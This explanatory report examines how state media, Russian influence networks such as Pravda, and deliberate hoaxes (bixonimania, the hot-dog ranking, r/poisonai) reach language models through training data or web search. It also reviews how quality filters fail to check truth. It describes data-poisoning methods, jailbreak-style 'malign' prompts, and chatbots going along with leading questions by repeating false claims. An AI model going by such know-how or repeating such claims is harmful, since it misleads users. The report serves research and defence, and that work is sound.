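Governments publish a great deal of slanted writing for readers at home and abroad, and crawlers collect it along with other web pages. The most thorough study of how this affects language models is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It combines nearly all the tracing methods in six linked studies, five of which are about China or start from it.

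Researchers compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public multilingual training collection, with text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. By matching sequences of five words, they found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, overlapped with the state's text. This was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. That figure is more relevant to questions about those leaders, because a model's answer depends mainly on text about the same subject.

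Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models produced the second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for general web text from CulturaX. They had therefore very probably trained on some of this material, or on other pages that reprinted it. A model that fails to complete a phrase may still have trained on it, because models seldom reproduce even ordinary web text.

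To test whether state-coordinated text changes a model's answers, researchers continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. After as few as 6,400 state-coordinated documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. If the documents had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. Answers in other languages shifted too, most of all in languages with similar writing systems, which share some tokens with Chinese.

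This training came last, as it did in the experiments with false capitals and Australian bushfires, and that probably made the effect larger. But a full pretraining run may include millions of such documents.

The last three studies examined finished commercial models. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions and with questions about Russia and North Korea. Across 37 countries in which one language is dominant, models answering in a country's language were more favourable to its government where the media were less free.

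The audits alone cannot establish the cause. Censors remove critical pages as well as commissioning friendly ones, and people who write in Chinese may hold different views from people who write in English. Either could make a model more favourable in Chinese, even if it was trained on no state-written articles. Waight and colleagues describe the comparison across countries as correlational, which is why they ran the training experiment. Together, the studies make a good case that state media contribute to the difference, but they don't measure how much. To measure that, a developer would have to train a commercial model twice, with and without the state's text.

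They also measured whether answers were favourable, not whether they were false. A favourable answer may be accurate, and a model can mislead by omission without stating anything false.

The Chinese state directs the coverage in these articles in order to influence readers, and this intent is well documented. The six studies contain no evidence that officials had language models in mind when they wrote it. Waight and colleagues warn that governments now have a stronger incentive to control their media in the hope of influencing models, but that is a prediction about future behaviour.

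A slant in a model's answers also doesn't imply that a government or anyone else planned it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues took large random samples from the training sets of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They used another language model to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by a factor of 1.66 to about 6.3. On eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models trained on it (r = 0.88). These stances are opinions, not falsehoods, and a correlation over eight issues is limited evidence that the data caused the models' stances. But we would expect such a correlation if models absorb the balance of views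 in ordinary, uncoordinated writing.

### Where one government supplies much of a language

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, looked for state media in many more languages. They took a list of state and public outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of media. They found the outlets' web addresses and extracted every matching page from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training collections made from Common Crawl. After dropping countries and languages with very few pages, they had 118 million articles in 114 languages. Removing repeats from different crawls would leave 58 million.

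The next table gives the share of each language's pages that came from state media, and the share of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets. The last column is the product of the two shares.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
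| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The headline figure for Uyghur therefore includes many pages from outlets Li and colleagues count as independent. "State media" in this data set includes the BBC and Norway's public broadcaster as well as Russia's RT. The controlled outlets also serve different sides. In 2025 State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which funds Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, as controlled. Li and colleagues do not judge whether any outlet's articles are true.

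Even with those qualifications, the result points to a weakness, because a few outlets can supply a tenth of the web text in a small language and presumably more of its text about politics. On many subjects, a model may have little else to learn from.

State media make up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different methods as well as different collections. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas Waight and colleagues searched for the outlets' wording, so they also caught reprints on other sites. If reprints explain much of the gap, a developer who blocked every official outlet would still collect a good deal of what those outlets wrote.

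State media account for between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Among those state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose much less, from about 0.14% to about 0.18%, because state media's total share fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The controlled share of state media rose most sharply from late 2024, when many independent publishers started to block crawlers and their pages fell several-fold. A training collection can therefore get worse when honest publishers leave it, even if nobody publishes anything new.

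Governments also differ greatly in how much they write for foreigners. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state outlets and found 215,984 English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. Where a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia had annexed Crimea, a Russian one wrote that the peninsula had "rejoined Russia". On most topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the statements. English training text also includes many other accounts of Crimea, such as those in newspapers and encyclopedias, but it may contain few other accounts of a topic that only the Russian outlets cover.

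### What a large model could recite

A completion test has traced one well-known false story from Russian state media into Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a very large base model with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports an audit of this model and of Common Crawl. DFRLab chose a base model because post-training makes memorised text harder to bring out.

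The investigators looked up material from several influence operations in the archive, then gave the model openings of known texts.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result of the completion test |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article about "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 archived pages | Not reproduced |
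| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages with no article text | Not reproduced |
| Press releases that Glassbridge sites carried | Readable text | One reproduced almost word for word |

The article, which RT published in January 2023, repeated a false story, popular with the Kremlin, about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Given the opening sentence, the model produced the rest. That is strong evidence that Meta trained the model on the article or on a copy. But a base model continues whatever text it is given, so the result doesn't show how the model would answer if asked whether the story was true, and DFRLab did not report asking it.

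RT is a Russian state broadcaster that writes for foreign audiences, so there is little doubt that its article was intended as propaganda for people. The model learned from it incidentally.

Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian operation that also targets readers abroad. The model did not reproduce its pages, and DFRLab takes this as a sign that pages in the archive do not always end up in the training data. That is true in general, but the test cannot show that Meta left these pages out, because the model may have trained on them without memorising their wording. Exact repetition could explain the contrast with RT. Common Crawl had saved the same RT article at least 17 times, while the 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News presumably included thousands of different articles. A model might also learn a claim repeated across thousands of articles without being able to reproduce any of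 them.

Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its articles failed to get into Common Crawl because its sites load them with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl saves each page without running the code, so it collected only an empty frame. DFRLab checked several of the saved pages and found no article text in any of them.

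The firms' press releases did not depend on JavaScript, and some of them reached the training data. The model completed an announcement from China Global Television Network about a documentary for the 20th anniversary of the Iraq War. It also produced the correct phone numbers and web addresses of companies named in other announcements. Press releases usually appear on many sites at once, so the model may have learned these from other sites. Most of what it reproduced was accurate.

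Luck seems to have played a large part in whether propaganda reached this model. The Glassbridge firms presumably chose JavaScript for their human visitors, and RT had no obvious reason to care how often an archive saved one article.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is different in that several investigators believe its operators write for machines. Its origins are older than ChatGPT, though. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 connected websites. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, divided them into three groups:

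- 147 sites carried news for places in Russia and Ukraine. The oldest dated from 2013, and much of their content was about sport, festivals and local institutions.
- 41 sites appeared between April and December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion. They aimed mainly at Russian speakers in Ukraine and favoured Russia much more openly.
- Five sites with "pravda" in their names began publishing in 2023 for readers in Western countries.

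Software fills the sites with posts copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translating them where necessary. The sites do no reporting of their own. The process is careless, and in one French article about Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, the translation program turned her surname into "the Column".

The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023, but few people read them. In November the sites averaged about 31,000 visits each, or roughly three per new article if they were still publishing at the same pace.

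The network has grown much larger since then. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks it, reports in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) that the network had published 15,046,455 articles by 28 October 2026, on 88 sites and in 47 languages. CheckFirst counted about 18,000 new articles a day over the preceding month. The network published 6.8 million articles in 2025 and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026, so its daily output has stopped rising and may have fallen slightly.

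Investigators are fairly sure who runs the Pravda network, but much less sure why. VIGINUM linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with CheckFirst, reached the same conclusion from a technical analysis of the sites. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025.

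### Is it really for machines?

*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, suggests that the network's operators may have built it to flood language models with pro-Russian text. The project calls this "LLM grooming". Its main evidence is that the sites were hard for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. Re: Russia, an analysis website, cites the project's finding that the network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 subscribers.

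The researchers also emphasised the volume of articles. From a sample of ten sites, they estimated that the whole operation published at least 3.6 million a year, and they thought the true number was higher. CheckFirst later counted nearly twice as many for 2025. The operation has so few readers that it is unclear whether the articles are meant for people.

DFRLab's audit found that the English site has a sitemap, which lists its pages, and a robots.txt file, which specifies where crawlers may go. Together these make it easy for a crawler to collect the whole site. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network's purpose is to influence language models.

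That seems too strong. Sitemaps are standard for sites meant to appear in search results, and VIGINUM had already found that these sites ranked near the top of Google for very specific queries about current events. The bad formatting may come from crude automation, and the small audience may mean that the propaganda failed, as it often does. The operators also used much the same method in 2022, when they were targeting residents of Ukrainian cities and ChatGPT had barely appeared.

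Other purposes would explain the same facts. The American Sunlight Project itself considers that the network may be meant to saturate the internet with pro-Russian material, or to make claims more believable to people by making them appear to come from many sources. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how the sites republish material from sanctioned outlets, giving those outlets a way around restrictions on their reach. VIGINUM concluded in early 2024 that the main aim was to present Russia's invasion favourably and to denigrate Ukraine.

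People also come across the material outside the sites. In March 2025, CheckFirst counted over 1,900 links to the network on Wikipedia, across editions in 44 languages. Such links can influence readers directly, lead crawlers to the sites, or raise the sites' ranking in search results.

Some supporters of Russia have thought about influencing training data. The Decoder, a news site about AI, quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who told a conference there that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI". His remark shows that the idea was in circulation, but not that TigerWeb acted on it.

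The best evidence of intent comes from a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions for disinformation work. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) report for Bloomberg on 73 files leaked from the company. The files include plans for imitation Wikipedias, news sites and fake think tanks to influence both search engines and chatbots. One planning document about Germany claims that 200,000 web pages already exist and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles.

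European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine, and Bloomberg used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in them had existed. At least one Russian organisation planned falsehoods for language models, according to what appear to be its own documents. The plans are not evidence that any model learned the falsehoods, and "training" might mean only getting pages into the search results that chatbots retrieve. The plans were also aimed at people, as a proposal for an imitation Armenian Wikipedia promised 5,000 human visitors a day.

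The evidence about Pravda includes nothing comparable from inside TigerWeb. Perhaps the operators built the network for people and search engines, and came to value its effect on chatbots only after journalists began writing about that effect. CheckFirst, which has followed the network more closely than almost anyone, leaves open whether influencing models is one of its purposes. If it is, the false claims in the articles count as planted falsehoods; otherwise, the articles are propaganda written for people and copied in very large numbers.

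### From 37 pages to 40,000

DFRLab's audit also found that Common Crawl's entire archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab attributes the increase to the higher value that Common Crawl's software gave the domain. Links on Wikipedia and elsewhere may have helped raise that value. The operators' own output has a limited effect, since the archive clearly missed most of it. CheckFirst counts 2.4 million articles on the English site by October 2026, far more than the archive held, even allowing for the year between the two counts.

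It is hard to say whether 40,000 is a lot. A single crawl has about two billion pages, so if one crawl included all 40,000, they would make up 0.002% of it. DFRLab still expects them to skew models' answers on matters of interest to Russia, and cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a large model. Those documents contained gibberish that no honest text contradicted, whereas Pravda's articles are mostly about the war in Ukraine, which a vast amount of other writing also covers.

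The network is most likely to succeed with narrow claims that few others mention. If a Telegram channel invents a story about a minor official and fifty Pravda sites republish it, there may be no accurate page about it. A filter for duplicates would also miss translated copies, because the Spanish and Polish versions share no wording. DFRLab expects a larger effect in languages with less training text, which is plausible, but its count covers only the English site.

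No completion test has yet settled whether a model learned from these pages. Most of the pages are newer than the December 2023 cutoff of the model in the audit, and DFRLab says base models of that size are rarely released. Olmo 3 is open to inspection, but its web pages stop at the end of 2024, when Common Crawl had only just begun to collect large numbers of pages from the English site. More recent models could have been trained on far more of them. JoyAI-LLM Flash, for example, was trained on Common Crawl pages up to October 2025, by which time the archive probably held tens of thousands of Pravda articles. How many got through the developers' filters is unknown.

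## When a chatbot repeats a false claim, did it learn it or look it up?

A chatbot can repeat a claim from a Pravda article it was never trained on, because many chatbots search the web while they answer. Journalists and researchers often say "poisoning the training data" whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or found it through search. In the best-known incidents of 2024 to 2026, though, the chatbots almost certainly looked the false claim up.

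### Five tests

Suppose a chatbot gives 1824 as the founding date of Tarnwick. An investigator who cannot see the training data can still look for signs of where the date came from.

| Test | Sign of retrieval | Sign of training | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the claim | Nobody had published it before the model's knowledge cutoff | None, since an older claim could have come by either route | The developer may have updated the model after the stated cutoff |
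| Web search turned off | The claim disappears | The claim persists over many attempts | The question may contain the claim |
| Citation | The answer links to the false page | None | The chatbot may list a page it did not rely on |
| Speed | The claim appears in answers within hours or days | The claim appears only with a new model, months later | A slow search engine may also take weeks to find a page |
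| Change to the page | The answer changes when the page does | The answer stays the same | Search engines keep old copies for a while |

The timing of a false claim can rule out training as its source but cannot prove that the model learned it in training. Collecting and filtering pages, then pretraining and post-training a model, takes months, so a claim that appears in a chatbot's answers the day after someone invented it must have come through retrieval.

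Only the test with search turned off can give much positive evidence that the chatbot learned the claim in training, but a leading question can undermine it. If a user asks why Tarnwick dates its founding to 1824, a model that has never read about the town may go along with the question. The investigator should leave the date out and ask many times, because guesses usually vary. The investigator should also ask about a similar false claim that nobody has published. A chatbot that accepts that claim too is probably deferring to the user.

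Developers can find out more easily because they can record whether a chatbot ran a search and which pages it opened, but outsiders rarely see those records.

### A third of answers, or a twentieth

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. They wrote for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The AI Incident Database's copy of the full report (2025) sets out the method. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, and put each to the chatbots in three ways:

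- An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally.
- A "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true and asked for details.
- A "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

NewsGuard's analysts judged that 151 of the 450 answers repeated the claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither. An answer that repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution counted as a repetition.

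The published examples show that chatbots failed on more than the malign prompts. Those made up a third of the total, so failing all of them and passing everything else would have produced a failure rate of 33.3%. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for a ban that never took place. Four repeated a false story when asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. But the report doesn't break down the results by type of prompt, so readers can't calculate how often an ordinary question led to a false answer.

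One of the answers about the effigy cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on 6 March, so the chatbot must have retrieved the article. Across the audit, 56 answers linked to Pravda stories that contained false claims. Some of those answers debunked the claim, so at least 95 of the 151 repetitions had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. The chatbots could have taken the claims in the answers without links from other sites, from their training or from the question itself.

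Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". The full report also explains how a flood of articles might affect training, but NewsGuard did not test for that. Some press coverage confused retrieval with training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) said the articles had got into the training data. Four months before the audit, Common Crawl's entire archive held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. The chatbots could have learned very little from the site through Common Crawl, although developers' own crawlers may have collected more.

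Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the ordinary web interfaces, running four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the citation to support the claim.

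The citations depended heavily on the type of prompt.

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Five about very specific claims in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three about broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |

The sample consists of only 13 prompts, each asked 32 times. For three of the four chatbots, repeated answers to a prompt differed only 3–4% of the time, so the repetition adds little information about how the chatbots would handle other claims. Alyukov and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

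### Why the two audits disagree

The audits differ almost sevenfold on how often chatbots repeated the claims, but much less on how often they linked to Pravda.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or confirmed the claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to Pravda | 12.4% | 8.2% |

Without the three prompts about broad, widely debunked claims, the last figure for Alyukov and colleagues would be 10.6%, close to NewsGuard's, though the counts are not quite equivalent because NewsGuard included only links to stories with false claims. The two studies therefore have roughly similar findings on how often a search brings up Pravda pages, and differ mainly on what the chatbots did with the claims.

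Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair. NewsGuard did count answers that repeated a claim with a caveat, but it classed an answer as a debunk if the answer identified the claim as misinformation.

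Differences in scoring probably explain only a small part of the gap. About ten of the answers that cited Pravda in the later audit presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports", and NewsGuard might have counted those as repetitions. Adding them would raise the rate from 5% to about 7%. Some answers without a Pravda link may also have been borderline, but reaching 33% would require a great many of them.

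The malign prompts seem likely to have mattered more, and so does the choice of chatbots, since NewsGuard tested six more products than the second audit did. Developers also had almost seven weeks to react to NewsGuard's findings before the second audit, which reused five of NewsGuard's prompts. Separating these causes would require running both sets of prompts on the same chatbots on the same day and scoring the answers by both methods.

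### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects on which little reliable information exists. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for search engines. If a user asks about an obscure event that no reputable outlet has covered, the search returns whatever there is, and a chatbot relying on it has nothing better to use. The absence of Pravda citations for widely debunked claims fits this explanation well.

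Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to deliberate "LLM grooming", reasoning that successful grooming would have led chatbots to cite Pravda across all types of prompts. That is doubtful, because a successful campaign would also have most of its effect where little accurate text competes with it. A data void can explain why a chatbot relies on a false page, but it doesn't explain why someone published the page.

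They accept that a campaign could target data voids. But they argue that Pravda copies whatever its sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject, and that a network targeting voids would concentrate on niche stories. This is reasonable evidence about the operators' method, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them.

The data-void explanation also does not account for most of the false answers. Of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, 17 did not use a Pravda link to support it. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini's false answers may have come from other sites, from its training data, or from a tendency to agree with the prompt.

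Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is an unlikely cause, because several chatbots confirmed the same claims and none made up web addresses. However, they built the prompts from the false claims, so chatbots that tend to accept a question's premise would also have confirmed the same claims. Neither audit reports repeating the questions with search turned off, which would have been the most direct check.

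Other reports have added more citations but have not made that comparison. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes answers in which ChatGPT and Gemini used Pravda content without disclosing the network's links to Russia. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported that researchers had found chatbots citing a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. This is evidence that chatbots were still retrieving propaganda more than a year after NewsGuard's audit drew attention to it. The RT article that Llama 3.1 reproduced almost word for word remains much better evidence that a model learned Russian propaganda in training.

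### The disease that nobody had

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, led the team that invented the eye condition bixonimania. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed). The first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024, and the preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May. One of the preprints stated that it was entirely made up, and the listed lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

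According to Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania in April 2024 as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Those answers came within about six weeks of the first blog post about the disease. If they drew on the first preprint at all, they did so within four days of its release. That is far too soon for the chatbots to have learned about the disease in pretraining, so they must have looked it up.

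In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she wanted to show her students how a claim gets from Common Crawl into a language model through training. She expected filters to stop the preprints, and she thought the blog posts mentioned the disease's name too few times to have an effect. Her surprise at the result would be justified if the models had needed to learn about the disease in pretraining, because a hundred planted documents were too few to teach models even a gibberish response to a trigger phrase, and she had posted four. Retrieval makes the result much less surprising, because nobody else had used the name and a search for it could find little except her team's pages.

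The chatbots also suggested bixonimania to users who had never mentioned it. Osmanovic Thunström describes conversations that began with pink eyelids and moved on to conjunctivitis and allergies. The chatbots brought up the invented disease only after the user had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A search for discoloured eyelids and blue light could have found the preprints, so the chatbots may have looked the disease up in these conversations too. If a chatbot suggested bixonimania with search turned off and without the user supplying the word, that would be good evidence that it had learned about the disease in training.

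By 2026, a chatbot could plausibly have learned about bixonimania in training, because developers had had two years to collect the pages and a journal article had cited the disease as an emerging condition. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT told *Nature* in March 2026 that bixonimania was probably a made-up label, then described it as real a few days later. The change could have come from different search results, or from a model that had learned both versions and gave each some probability.

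The disease's name would help an investigator tell whether a chatbot had learned the claim in training. Doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry, so a model relying only on the name would probably describe a mental disorder. If it described sore eyelids and blue light without searching, its training data must have included text about the disease, though perhaps from an article about the hoax.

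### A hot-dog champion in under a day

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website. It ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs and put him first, citing a championship in South Dakota that does not exist. According to Germain's account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google Search were all repeating the ranking less than 24 hours later, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

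Schneier, a security expert, introduces this as an example of how little it takes to poison training data, but the chatbots repeated the claim too soon to have learned it in training. Germain also ran an informal version of the test in which the page changes. Some answers had noted that the article might be a joke, so he added a statement that it was not satire. For a while afterwards, the chatbots' answers seemed to treat the article more seriously. The edit could not have affected the answers if the chatbots had only learned the original article in training.

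The correction spread the same way. Schneier published his post at 7:01 one morning, and at 10:42 an anonymous reader posted a comment containing an answer from the chatbot Grok. The answer described the ranking as Germain's invention and listed Schneier's blog among the places that had covered the stunt. If the comment is genuine, Grok had found the post less than four hours after it was published.

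A false ranking of hot-dog eaters is harmless, but companies can exploit the same weakness. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes AI answers that relied on a company's fake study of its own medical product, and others that took financial advice from sponsored articles. The chatbots retrieved these pages, which may have been written mainly to sell things to people.

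### The president and the rabies

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members make up misinformation for AI models to absorb. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) reproduces one of the posts, in which Vice President JD Vance, aged 205, infects the president with a bite, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., vouches for the bite's safety in an article written in red crayon.

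The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) describes how the joke got from the forum to the search engine. A site called WKNA49 turned it into what looked like a news report. DuckDuckGo's answer cited that report and an unrelated ABC News article. The ABC link made it look as though a major broadcaster had confirmed the story.

Several tests point to retrieval here. The answer cited the false page. It gave 7 June as the date of death, and journalists were reporting the error by 25 June, so a model would have had at most 18 days to learn it. The answer also came from Search Assist, which, according to DuckDuckGo, scans the web, generates a short answer from what it finds and always links to one or two sources. The company corrected the result and said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked".

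Some accounts nevertheless describe it as a training problem. Gray writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the claim, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) treats the episode as data poisoning. The confusion is understandable because the people who planted the story wanted to affect training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them large amounts of bad information.

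The forum began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members can evidently influence a search feature, but nothing yet shows that they have changed what a model learns. The rabies story would be a poor way to do that, because a huge number of accurate pages describe what Trump did after 7 June.

Reddit is trying to stop them. A spokesperson told Gray that the company uses language models to detect coordinated fake behaviour and that its recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that brands do much the same thing as the poisoning groups when they publish text hoping chatbots will mention them.

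### What would show that a model had learned it

The four cases leave open whether any model has also learned these claims. An investigator could test for that as follows:

1. Choose a claim that nobody had published before a known date, preferably one with an unusual name or wording.
2. Find two versions of a model, one with a knowledge cutoff before that date and one with a later cutoff, and run both without access to the web.
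3. Ask neutral questions many times, and include questions about a similar claim that nobody has published.
4. If the training data is public, check whether the false page or a copy is in it.

If only the later version repeats the claim, and it does not accept the unpublished claim, it very probably learned the claim from its training text. This would not show which page it learned from. Finding that out would require training the model with and without a suspected page, which is expensive for a large model.

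Bixonimania is well suited to this test because the date and the word are both known. The hot-dog ranking is less suitable because most pages that now mention it describe the hoax, so a model with a later cutoff may have learned the truth before it encounters Germain's original article. Pravda's articles are even harder to use because they copy claims from other outlets, and a model that repeats one may have learned it from the original source.

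The accidental phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" comes closer than any of these cases to showing that a model learned an error in training, because Snoswell and colleagues had models continue passages of text instead of asking a chatbot that could search.

### Why the route matters

Search companies can block a page or correct an answer without changing the model, as DuckDuckGo did. A learned claim stays in the model until the developer removes it, and even then it remains in any open-weight copies people have already downloaded. A filter on training data would not have prevented the hot-dog or rabies answers, and blocking WKNA49 in a search engine would not correct a model that had already trained on its report.

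Blocking a site also may not keep its claims out of a chatbot's search results. Sadeghi and Blachez note that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, and that its stories would remain available from the outlets it copies.

Planting a claim also takes much less effort when a chatbot can look it up. Germain needed one page and less than a day. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which a short passage in a single comment could make AI search tools output spam fairly consistently. One comment would have practically no effect on pretraining. But a claim that does get into training can influence answers even when the chatbot runs no search, and the user then sees no link that might arouse suspicion.

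The same page can reach a chatbot through both training and search. A chatbot might retrieve a page with the wrong date for Tarnwick this week, and a crawler might save that page next month to train a model released next year. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) warn that text written to fill a data void can reach a model through its training data and through searches about breaking news. They suggest that developers watch for subjects that only little-known sites discuss heavily.

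## Can falsehoods be filtered out or corrected?

A search company can block a false page as soon as somebody reports it, but a model developer has to recognise the page among billions of others before training or undo its effect afterwards.

### How quality filters score a page

A quality filter usually compares each page with text the developer considers good. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes the DCLM classifier, which Olmo 3's developers later adapted. It was trained on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a machine-written collection of instructions and answers. The rest were questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each joined to its top-voted answer, which needed a vote score of at least five. Reddit users' votes therefore partly determine what the filter counts as a good page.

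The classifier then scores every page by how closely it resembles these examples, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains. A lively answer to the question "Why is Tarnwick so proud of its age?" would score well whether it gave 1842 or 1824. An accurate page in a different style may score lower. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same kinds of examples and suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news style as a sign of low quality, because the random web pages included many well-written articles.

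The filter for FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, is a classifier trained to reproduce Llama 3's ratings of pages. The classifier is much smaller than Llama 3, which would cost too much to run on the whole web. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reprints the rating instructions, which tell Llama 3 to award up to five points for a page's usefulness in schools. The multilingual version of the instructions in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) awards the fourth point partly for "a clear and consistent writing style", but none of the five points depends on whether the page is true.

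Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much style alone can change such a score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three filters they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. With a pass mark of three, the filters let through 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages whose originals had scored two or less. Most of these pages still failed, so good style is not enough by itself. But someone planting a falsehood can also choose an educational subject and write the page well from the start.

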